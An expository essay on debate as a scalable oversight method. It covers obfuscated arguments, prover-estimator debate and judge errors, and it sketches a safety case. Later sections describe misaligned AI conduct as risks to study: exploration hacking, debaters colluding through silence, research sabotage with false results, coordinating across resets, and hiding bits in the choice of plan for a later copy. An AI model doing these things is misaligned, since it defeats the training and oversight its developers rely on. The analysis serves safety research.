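The starting probability that a plan is safe also matters, and it may be very low when Alice searches through many plans. Suppose only one plan in a thousand is safe, and Alice draws plans at random until one gets past a Bob who finds 90% of flaws. She will need about ten attempts on average. The plan she ends up with has only about a 1% chance of being safe, because Bob lets through about a hundred unsafe plans for every safe one.

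Table 9: probability that a surviving plan is safe

| Share of plans that are safe | One objector | Three independent objectors | Three with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 1% |

The table assumes that each objector finds 90% of flaws. In CEGIS, the objections already on the list also remove unsafe plans, so the share of safe plans rises from round to round. But the list contains only flaws that Bob has found, so it doesn't remove plans whose flaws he always misses.

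### Random floods and chosen floods

The simplest objector is a program that generates floods at random and tries each one on the plan. Suppose a plan fails in one flood out of a million. The probability that 10,000 random floods include a fatal one is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. A 95% chance of finding one would take about three million floods, or about 35 days of work for a judge who needs a second for each. If only one of the 2^40 floods is fatal, 10,000 random trials have less than one chance in a hundred million of finding it.

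Random testing is a good way to estimate how often a plan fails. If a plan works in 10,000 random floods, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such floods. This may be enough if the town cares about how often the plan fails and real floods resemble the random ones. But it is very weak evidence that the plan works in every flood.

Bob can do better by reading the plan. Suppose the plan tells the hospital to leave by whichever of twenty roads is open. The plan fails if all twenty are closed, so Bob can name a flood that closes them all, unless the town has ruled that out. A program that closes each road with probability one half would close all twenty in about one flood in a million (1 in 2^20), so it would have about a 1% chance of finding the problem in 10,000 attempts. The judge checks only the flood Bob names, so he can try as many as he likes in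 private, as long as he can predict H.

Reading the plan helps only when its text shows where to look for a counterexample. In the program that fails on two secret primes, Bob can see the faulty instruction but can't work out an input that triggers it, and random testing would almost certainly never find one. If Alice had to attach a step-by-step argument for her program, Bob could win by finding a mistake in the argument, without finding either prime.

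## Proving that no objection works by splitting the claim into parts

Alice can argue that there is no fatal flood, and a good argument can cover a trillion cases in a few lines. Take the claim that n × (n + 1) is even for every 40-bit number n. Testing each n separately would take about a trillion multiplications. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and an even number times any whole number is even, so the claim holds for every n.

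Attacking the argument instead of the plan helps Bob only if the mistakes in a bad argument are easier to find than the floods that defeat a bad plan.

### Proofs that a computer can check

If Alice writes her argument in a formal language such as Lean 4, Bob doesn't need to look for mistakes. A program reads the proof and accepts it only if every line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The time this takes depends on the length of the proof, however many floods the proof covers. Write π for the proof and V for the program that checks it. If V accepts π as a proof that x passes against every y, then x does pass, and Alice can answer the town's question by showing that

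∃x ∃π V(x, π)

Both quantifiers are now "there exists", so the plan and its proof together form one witness. If the proof is short, this is an NP question, and the judge doesn't need an objector.

Some safe plans may have no short proof, because NP probably doesn't equal coNP. Alice also needs a mathematical description of H, and a resident's opinion doesn't provide one unless somebody first writes down assumptions about what residents would say.

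A proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose the manufacturer wants a program that sorts lists, and writes the specification as "the output is in ascending order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification on every input, and Alice could prove it in a line or two. The manufacturer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even with a formal proof, the judge therefore has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the program or the proof. Bob can help by giving an example that satisfies the statement but is plainly wrong, such as an empty output for the list 3, 1, 2.

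### When Bob knows there is a mistake but can't find it

When the parts of an argument need human judgement, Alice can break her claim into smaller ones until a person can judge each of them. For example, to argue that plan C works in every flood, she could claim separately that it works in every flood that leaves the first road open and in every flood that closes that road. She could then split each of those claims by whether the second road is open, and so on. In the debate about counting primes, Bob defeated a false claim of this kind by always disputing the half that contained the error.

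To do that, Bob has to know which half to dispute. Suppose he has seen thousands of similar plans fail and is sure that this one fails too, but can't say in which flood. He can then only guess at each split. If the plan fails in just one of 2^40 floods, his forty guesses lead to it about once in a trillion debates.

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* and called such arguments obfuscated. Both debaters know that an obfuscated argument contains a mistake, but neither can efficiently find it. Their first example is whether RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, has any prime factors other than itself. It does, and the honest debater can show this with a quick test and a proof that the test is always correct. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no such factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one claim is false, but if the honest debater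 always knew which one to dispute, she could use this knowledge to factor RSA-2048.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, saying that it must contain a mistake he can't find. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's is wrong at some unknown point. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost any step in the dishonest one.

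Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Her opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence for her proof, while her own failure to find a factor would mean little.

They found no such difference in the human debates about physics that they ran at OpenAI. As far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments were also long. Two written out for comparison had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement over any claim at the bottom was between about 100% and 96% confidence, and a judge often needed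 to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest debater.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano also give a method that works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and which one it is depends on A. The debater then splits "A" in the same way with a new statement B, and splits "if A, then F" with a new statement C. This gives four claims:

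1. If B, then A.
2. If claim 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Table 10: which of the four claims is false

| A | B | C | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | 1 |
| false | false | either | 2 |
| true | either | true | 3 |
| true | either | false | 4 |

Someone who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true has to give each of the four claims a 75% chance of being true. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true. The debater who built the argument doesn't know which claim is false either.

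In a debate about physics, the dishonest debater would choose sub-claims that sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing one that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough of these, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough useful false assumptions that the answer is easy to defend.

A rule against long arguments would also exclude many honest ones. An expert may know an answer from years of experience with similar problems. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace that experience with an argument made of many small steps, which may have little to do with how the expert reached the answer. The expert might then be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in the argument.

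Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if checking random steps would reveal its flaws. That requires the argument to be small or robust. A robust argument reaches a wrong conclusion only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

### Testing Alice with planted questions

One way to save the longer arguments would be to test whether Alice can know what she claims. In the factoring example, she divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposed that Bob multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about an interval that he knows contains a factor. If the copy says the interval contains none, Bob produces the factor and wins.

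For this to work, Bob must be able to make up questions whose answers he knows, and Alice must be unable to distinguish them from the real ones. The post gives an example where the first condition fails. A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text with a code chosen in advance. If every question is to find a text with the same fixed code, Bob can't make up one whose answer he knows. But if the code can differ between questions, he can pick a text first, compute its code and ask for a text with that code.

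A commenter objected that Alice could answer "I don't know" to a planted question. One of the researchers agreed that this would count against her only if the two questions were similarly difficult, and said the team didn't know how to state that similarity formally. The researcher also mentioned another protocol with better properties.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced, Bob doesn't have to say where the mistake is. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

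1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no". Bob gives the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims, with an agreed rule for working out the claim's answer from theirs.
3. Bob goes through the sub-claims in order and gives a probability for each, taking the answers to the earlier ones into account. After each estimate, a trusted random draw settles the answer with the probability he gave.
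4. The rule combines the drawn answers into an answer to the current claim. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After d rounds of splitting, a human judge decides the last claim, and Alice gains or loses by comparing Bob's estimate with that verdict. If the claim rests on evidence from Alice, a copy of her that has not seen the debate supplies it, so she can't adapt it to the dispute.

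Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. Bob thinks a factor is equally likely to lie on either side, so he gives the first claim a probability of 50%. If that claim is drawn as true, he gives the second a probability of zero, because a factor must then lie above X. At least one of the two drawn answers is therefore always "false", which matches his certainty that RSA-2048 is not prime. If he had given each claim 50% independently, both would have been drawn as true a quarter of the time, and Alice could have exploited the inconsistency.

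With more sub-claims, Bob's estimates are even harder to fault. If one of q sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, he can give each a 1/q probability of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is wrong by only 1/q. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, his error falls to about 1/q². An honest Alice could have pointed to a sub-claim where Bob was badly wrong.

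### Why an honest prover still gets paid

Bob might try to exploit this by being doubtful about everything. The payoffs prevent him from gaining by it if the stability condition holds, meaning that small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. Let ρ be the largest factor by which errors can grow. For example, if Bob's estimate for every sub-claim is off by at most 0.1, the combined answer can be off by at most 0.1ρ.

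Suppose Alice claims that a flood wall will hold. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of seven inspection reports are sound, and six of them are. Bob would have to deny three of the six sound reports to overturn the majority. If he picks the three at random each time, he denies each sound report half the time, so ρ is 2. With one round of splitting, up to 1/4 is at stake on the first answer, 1/2 on the consistency check and 1 on the judge's verdict.

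Table 11: Alice's average payoff for her true claim

| What Bob does | First answer | Consistency check | Judge's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives true estimates throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives the wall a 20% chance, then true estimates for the reports | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Gives the wall a 20% chance and each sound report a 60% chance | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's, so he does best by telling the truth. If he gives a false estimate for the wall, he has to either contradict it later or give false estimates for the reports. Because the stakes double each round, both options carry the same penalty. For other values of ρ, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

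The protocol's completeness guarantee is that, with d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice gets at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however much computing power he has. This requires stability, and it requires Alice to know the answer to every sub-claim her argument could lead to.

The soundness guarantee limits how much Alice can earn by answering wrongly. For any fixed strategy of hers, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to about P/ρ^(d+1), where P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs only a limited amount more computing power than Alice, and the bound holds even if her arguments are unstable. If she answered every question wrongly, her payoff would be close to zero. So although an honest Alice can lose her reward when her argument is unstable, instability doesn't help a dishonest one.

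The proof constructs Bob from Alice. It starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice could use some pattern to tell these estimates from the truth, the proof corrects them, until she can no longer tell the difference. The number of corrections is limited, so Bob's final program is not too large. Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about two million for seven, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

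### The correction of July 2026

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version and uses a different stability condition. The 2025 condition required errors to shrink as answers were combined. If each of Bob's estimates, given the earlier answers, was off by less than ε, the combined answer had to be off by less than ρε, with ρ below 1. The new condition applies to Bob's overall probability for each part, regardless of how he links the parts, and lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ at every level, where ρ can now exceed 1.

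Depending on how the sub-claims are linked, the chance of error in the whole claim can be smaller or larger than in each part. Suppose a claim rests on the majority of three true sub-claims, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. If he treats them as independent, the majority is false 2.8% of the time. If he instead makes them fail only in pairs, with a 5% chance for each of the three pairs, each sub-claim is still false 10% of the time, but the majority is false 15% of the time.

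The payoff guarantee also changed. In 2025, an honest Alice could expect almost 1/n for a question of length n. She can now expect 1/ρ^(d+1), which depends on how sensitive her argument is and how many rounds it takes. A trainer would have to run on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, compared with q^d if Bob picked among q sub-claims at random in every round.

### Which questions the guarantee covers

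The main results concern questions whose true answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that people could check step by step, and Alice needs that proof. For the town's question, a proof of "yes" must cover every flood, and a proof of "no" must cover every plan. Some questions in Σ₂P have no such proof, unless NP equals coNP.

Within these limits, prover-estimator debate can save the debaters a lot of work, because Alice only has to expand the parts of her argument that come up in the debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, she writes out the entire argument so that Bob can point to a line.

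The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that Bob can use whatever Alice knows. In the discussion below the summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that if Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't handle. A program that fails only on two primes that only Alice knows would be an example.

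### Checking a part at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument, in which Bob no longer has to estimate anything. Alice splits her claim into parts and says whether each is true, and these answers must together imply the answer she gave for the whole. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few parts, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random and the debate continues with it. After d rounds, a human judge checks the last claim.

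One example is an AI system that does social science research and claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 papers meet both conditions. If most of the 99 don't, then at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding one she is wrong about.

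If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single wrong one makes her claim false. A random pick would find it only one time in fifty, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, he doesn't have to check any of them, because Alice loses once he points out that her claim depends on every one of the 50 papers.

To make this precise for any rule of combination, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of parts critical if the conclusion would change when all of Alice's answers in the set were reversed. Give each part i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible total weight:

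ρ = min Σ t_i, where Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every critical set B

In the example with 66 papers, any 17 of them form a critical set. Giving each paper a weight of 1/17 is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each paper is a critical set on its own and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

Bob picks part i with probability t_i/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she answered wrongly form a critical set, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds in each later round, so over d rounds he reaches a claim that the judge can see is false with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

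For ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob's chance of catching a false answer in one debate is 1 in 64. About 290 debates, each needing one human judgement, would give him a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If every claim has 99 parts, a complete check would cover 99³ claims, or almost a million. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to write out all the claims.

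The ρ in this formula is the same as in the revised version of prover-estimator debate, but the new protocol has stronger guarantees, which hold for each question separately. Bob can use the same method against every Alice because she can't influence which part he draws. His chance of finding the flaw is no lower even if she alone knows where it is. An honest Alice wins against every Bob, as long as she has an argument that stays within the limit for ρ and can answer every part of it. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both players, meaning that neither has to predict what the other will do. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best estimates depend on how Alice plays.

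Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. In their proof, Bob and the judge work together and see Alice's whole argument, with a different question for people at the end of each branch. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ, Bob and the judge still need about ρ^d answers from people to be reliably right. With fewer, they would probably miss some small set of answers that reverses the conclusion. This total includes every answer that Bob looks up by predicting what people would say, so the result doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate's use of a single judgement. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could get past the limit by making another assumption about human judgement, or by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

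### What this means for "no objection works"

The definition of ρ has a direct consequence for claims of the form "for all y". We derive it by applying Li and colleagues' calculation of the sensitivity of a conclusion that needs every part to be true.

Suppose Alice splits "no flood defeats plan C" into q parts, each covering some of the floods, and says that all of them are true. One false part makes the whole claim false, so each part is a critical set on its own. Each therefore needs a weight of at least 1, and the total is

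ρ = q

After d rounds of splitting, ρ^d = q^d, which is the number of claims at the bottom of the argument, so random checking saves no work over checking them all. For the town, forty splits by open and closed roads give ρ = 2 and d = 40, so random checking takes 2^40 checks, the same as trying every flood. Splitting the floods differently doesn't help as long as each flood ends up in its own part. Prover-estimator debate has the same difficulty, because an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff shrinks to 1/2^41.

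Checking parts at random takes little work when the claim would stay true even if some parts failed. For example, the town might consider a single flood and ask a person whether each of 10,000 households could get out.

Table 12: how a margin reduces the number of checks

| What the town requires | What Alice says | ρ | Checks for a 99% chance of finding a false "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% get out | 95% do | 6.3 | 27 |
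| 80% get out | 81% do | 80 | about 360 |
| 80% get out | exactly 80% do | 8,000 | 7,920 |
| everybody gets out | everybody does | 10,000 | 9,900 |

The last column assumes that Alice's claim is false by the smallest possible number of households, and that Bob never checks the same household twice. Bob needs few checks in the first row because Alice would have to lie about at least 1,501 households, but in the last row she only has to lie about one. The robust computations of Chen, Kalai and Xi have a margin like the one in the first row, and Li and colleagues show that they have a low ρ.

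A claim without a margin can still take little work to check if Alice finds a short argument for it. For example, she might argue that every road in plan C runs above the 20-metre contour and that no flood the town plans for gets that high. This argument consists of one claim about the floods and forty about the roads. All 41 have to be true, so ρ is 41, but the judge can check them all, and together they cover a trillion floods. How much work it takes to prove a "for all" claim therefore depends on the argument Alice can find, which may be much shorter than the list of objections.

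Alice could also try to create a margin by giving several pieces of evidence for each part and going by the majority. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving used a method dating back to von Neumann to prove that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable. But if three engineers approve a bridge from the same faulty drawing, their approvals count as only one piece of evidence. The protocol doesn't check whether evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell.

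The single-prover proofs for PSPACE evaluate the question at numbers other than 0 and 1, which spreads out errors so that a few random checks can find them. Irving explained in the discussion that the protocol excludes this method by requiring Alice to know the answer to every sub-claim. She may know that a plan is safe without being able to compute these extra values.

### The case against fragile arguments and its cost

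Li and colleagues think it reasonable to reject an argument that depends on every one of its parts when each part needs human judgement. People make mistakes, and a single mistake can reverse the conclusion of such an argument. If a judge is right about each of 50 papers 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all 50 is about 61%. If Alice has 66 papers and needs 50, the judge would have to be wrong about 17 of them to reverse the conclusion, which is extremely unlikely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares the stability condition to a practice in medicine and other sciences, where researchers combining many studies leave out one at a time to see whether the overall result changes.

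However, the protocols reject some true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are correct and support the assumption, the assumption counts as justified, but an honest Alice loses if she has no other argument for it. Similarly, both debaters may know that an evacuation plan is safe, but if their only argument covers the floods one at a time, the town can't accept the plan based on the debate.

For this reason, Barnes wrote in response to the 2025 paper that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the original examples, and noted that it excluded any proof in which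 every step must be correct. The revised condition no longer excludes such proofs outright, but by the derivation above, verifying them takes as much work as a complete check.

Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, the problem may be rare in practice, because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find. For example, a model that has learned to translate without ever seeing a translation may have no short argument for why a particular sentence means what it does. Second, a protocol might be able to recognise when the debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed, if any part were. The proof that a primality test works is such an argument, because a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed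 step is correct.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests treating the two kinds of claim separately, using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would work well if every claim that must be exactly right were mathematical. In the town, a computer could check that all 10,000 routes stay above the water, and a debate could settle whether at least 80% of households would follow the instructions. But the claim that every household could manage its route requires human judgement and allows no exceptions, so neither method makes it easy to check.

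## Judge errors, training incentives and answers chosen for hidden reasons

A safe plan has to pass every check, so one wrong verdict can make it appear unsafe. Suppose that in Table 1 the judge misreads the map for plan C against objection 4 and records a fail. The judge's verdicts now match Table 2, and Bob wins by naming objection 4. If the judge instead wrongly recorded a pass for the same check in Table 2, Alice would have a winning plan that isn't safe. An inspector who checked one of the sixteen cells at random would probably miss the error, but debaters who can predict the judge's verdicts will choose the cell that contains it.

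### How the debaters find the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge is wrong about one objection in 1,000. The mistakes are scattered independently, but the judge always makes the same mistake about the same plan and flood. If plan C is sound and Bob can choose among 10,000 objections, the probability that at least one of them misleads the judge is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

On average, the judge would wrongly accept ten objections to a sound plan, and Bob needs only one of them. If Bob can predict the judge's mistakes, a judge who is right 99.9% of the time would therefore reject almost every sound plan.

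Alice can exploit the judge's mistakes by choosing which plan to propose. Suppose the judge sometimes overlooks a danger but never imagines one. A plan that fails in a single flood then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing every check. If Alice can choose among 10,000 such plans, the probability that at least one passes is again 0.99995. If the judge also imagines dangers, Bob can use those mistakes against Alice, and only about one such plan in 22 million survives every objection. But if the town has 2^40 plans and each fails in one flood, Alice still has about 50,000 unsafe plans that no objection from Bob can defeat.

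These figures depend on the judge's mistakes being repeatable. If they were momentary slips, Bob couldn't tell which objection would benefit from one, and whichever he chose would mislead the judge one time in 1,000. Going by the majority of five independent judges would reduce that to about one time in 100 million. But *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that human judges' biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that all five judges share.

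*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar selection effect in research done by AI systems. The mistakes that remain after optimisation tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, so experience with human researchers may be a poor guide to finding them.

### Whether rebuttals repair the mistakes

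Alice could try to correct the judge by answering Bob's misleading objection. Suppose her answer works for nine misleading objections out of ten. The probability that Bob still has one she can't answer is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. To bring it down to 1%, her answers would have to work for 999 misleading objections out of 1,000.

The judge can also give the wrong verdict. Table 13 assumes that a debater has 10,000 possible moves at each turn and that the judge gets one complete debate in 1,000 wrong. It again assumes that her mistakes are scattered across the possible debates, and that she would make the same mistake if she judged the same debate again.

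Table 13: chance that a plan wins under best play

| Last move in the debate | Sound plan | Plan that fails in every flood |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's objection | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| Alice's rebuttal | practically 100% | 64% |
| Bob's answer to the rebuttal | practically 0 | practically 0 |

In this model, whoever moves last gets 10,000 chances to find a mistake by the judge that favours them, so the outcome depends more on who moves last than on whether the plan is good.

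Researchers studying game-playing programs found a similar effect in the 1980s. Such a program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a fallible rule, and assumes each player will choose the best move. Looking further ahead usually improves play, but in some artificial games it makes play worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises Nau and colleagues' explanation, in which the effect is strongest when each position offers many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the scoring rule distinguishes only a few levels.

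A debate with a trillion possible objections and a pass-or-fail verdict has many moves and only two possible outcomes. But similar floods usually get similar verdicts, so the judge's mistakes will tend to cluster, and more plans will be judged without any mistakes than Table 13 assumes. Nau and colleagues also found that the effect was not widespread in real games, although it can occur in parts of chess and some variants of kalah.

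In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran one program with two scoring rules. Deeper search made decisions worse when the rule detected wins only at the end of the game, but not when it detected them at various earlier stages. If this carries over to debate, rebuttals should help more when the judge can recognise a decisive point as soon as a debater makes it, for example by tracing a route on the map, than when the judge has only a general impression at the end.

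### Letting the objector overrule the judge

Another approach is to accept only arguments that would survive some mistakes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. To represent these mistakes, Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the judge answers a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives wrong answers to any fraction ε of the questions.

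Suppose the questions are whether each of 10,000 households could get out in a given flood, and ε is 1 in 1,000. Bob can then replace ten answers. If the town requires 80% of households to get out and 95% can, ten changes aren't enough to overturn the result, so Alice wins. But if every household must get out, Bob can defeat a plan that would achieve this by changing one answer. The rule stops Alice from exploiting the judge's mistakes, but it makes claims with no margin for error impossible to defend. Such claims also took a lot of work to check in the protocols that rely on stability.

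The set of questions used to measure ε also matters. If the fraction covers questions about every town in the country, Bob may be able to mark all 10,000 questions about this town. A commenter made this point with a judge that can tell whether any given computer program eventually stops. The answers about one program are a tiny fraction of all the answers, so Bob could replace them all, and Alice could win only if she could prove her claim without the judge.

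Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters put to them. Suppose people are wrong about one everyday question in 1,000, and all the mistakes concern footbridges at night. If the debaters learn to steer half their disputes to footbridges at night, the judge could be wrong in half the debates. A trainer can see which questions the debaters ask, but may not know how often people answer them correctly.

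Bob's classifier is also too large to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. In Irving's solution, which resembles cross-examination, the trainer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff says whether to mark it, and the trainer then resets him so that he remembers nothing. The trainer also tests Cliff on random questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. However, Cliff has to work out which questions to mark before he knows how the debate will go. Irving suggests building the classifier during the debate instead, but does not know how to do this when different parts of the argument involve overlapping questions.

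When a commenter asked how anybody could measure ε without knowing the right answers, a reply suggested comparing people's usual answers with those of larger, more expert teams that had more time. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. That would show how much protection they could have while still doing useful work, but not how much they needed.

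*Can we trust the judge?* proposes training debaters against models of known cognitive biases. After such training, Alice and Bob could still exploit biases that nobody has described. The paper also proposes using signal detection theory to measure separately how well a judge distinguishes sound plans from unsound ones and how readily the judge rejects plans in general. A judge who rejects too many plans out of caution needs a different remedy from one who can't tell which plans are sound.

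### What training has to deliver

The proofs about best play assume debaters who already play well, so training has to produce such debaters. Training rewards Bob whenever the judge rules for him, whether or not the flaw he points to is real. Suppose training has gone well and 990 of Alice's 1,000 plans are sound. Bob finds the flaws in nine of the ten unsound plans and misleads the judge about 20 of the sound ones. Of his 29 wins, 20 reward him for misleading the judge, which is more than two-thirds. This share grows as Alice improves, because Bob can win against a sound plan only if the judge makes a mistake.

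The debaters must also be able to learn while their opponent changes. Li and colleagues say that training is much more stable in practice when honesty is a dominant strategy, as in their protocol, than when Bob's best play depends on Alice's, as in prover-estimator debate. Their guarantee still depends on the judge being right about the last claim.

Another danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain moves so that training can't reinforce them. Suppose Bob knows the one flood that defeats Alice's plan but never names it. Naming it would win him the debate, but training can reward only the objections he tries, and random variation would almost never produce that one.

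If Alice and Bob share a goal that differs from the trainer's, Bob's silence amounts to cooperation, and they don't need to exchange a message to arrange it. The game is zero-sum, so Bob gives up a reward each time he stays silent. But if the same model plays both sides, it gains as Alice what it loses as Bob.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for about twelve hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The main worry is that it will sabotage research, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

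1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit ε while the system is in use, because the company keeps training it through debate.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

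For the first claim, the company could observe that further training brings little improvement. But the debaters might have settled into a mediocre pair of strategies, or one of them might be holding back. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main danger, but they call this mostly a hunch and leave the evidence for it blank. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back. One idea is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that neither was concealing much. However, the strength of this test depends on how well the training method gets Bob to try new objections.

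The second claim compares the debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and consults a judge on each. Buhl and colleagues have to show that debate closely approximates this procedure and that the procedure usually finds the truth. They expect judges' random errors to cancel out over training, so they are concerned with systematic errors. They suggest testing judges in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not apply to subjects where nobody can check the answers. The sketch also uses a model to imitate the human judge, so the company would have to show that this model isn't deliberately misrepresenting what people would say.

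The sketch also leaves out the evidence that small errors won't change the procedure's answer. Another weakness is that a debater might exploit ambiguous words. Cross-examination guards against this, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which doesn't.

The third and fourth claims work only if the system needs many bad actions to do serious harm. Suppose sabotage requires 50 bad actions, and the system takes 10,000 actions before it is reset, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000. It would make about ten errors, too few for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error, and UK AISI warns in its research agenda that a sufficiently advanced model might choose where it fails. But errors from several runs could add up to sabotage if the system could coordinate across resets.

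The town can't use this argument for its evacuation plan. It prints one plan, and a single error in that plan could be fatal, so a low average error rate over many questions is not enough. Buhl and colleagues say their argument doesn't yet cover such high-stakes cases and isn't very strong with current techniques even for low-stakes ones.

### The freedom that "there exists" leaves

Even with a perfect judge and a perfect objector, Alice may have several correct answers to choose from. If the town asks for a plan that survives every flood and 1,024 plans do, she can name any of them. She might choose one that sends everybody past a particular shop, or one that leaves a certain building empty for an hour. Bob has no valid objection, because the plan is safe and H checks nothing else. The town could add a rule about shops, but somebody would have to think of it first.

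The choice among 1,024 plans can also carry ten bits of hidden information, since 2^10 = 1,024. Across a hundred such questions, Alice could pass on 1,000 bits, perhaps to a later copy of herself. *How to safely use an optimizer* raises the same concern about powerful search programs, which might return a solution that meets the request but also serves another purpose.

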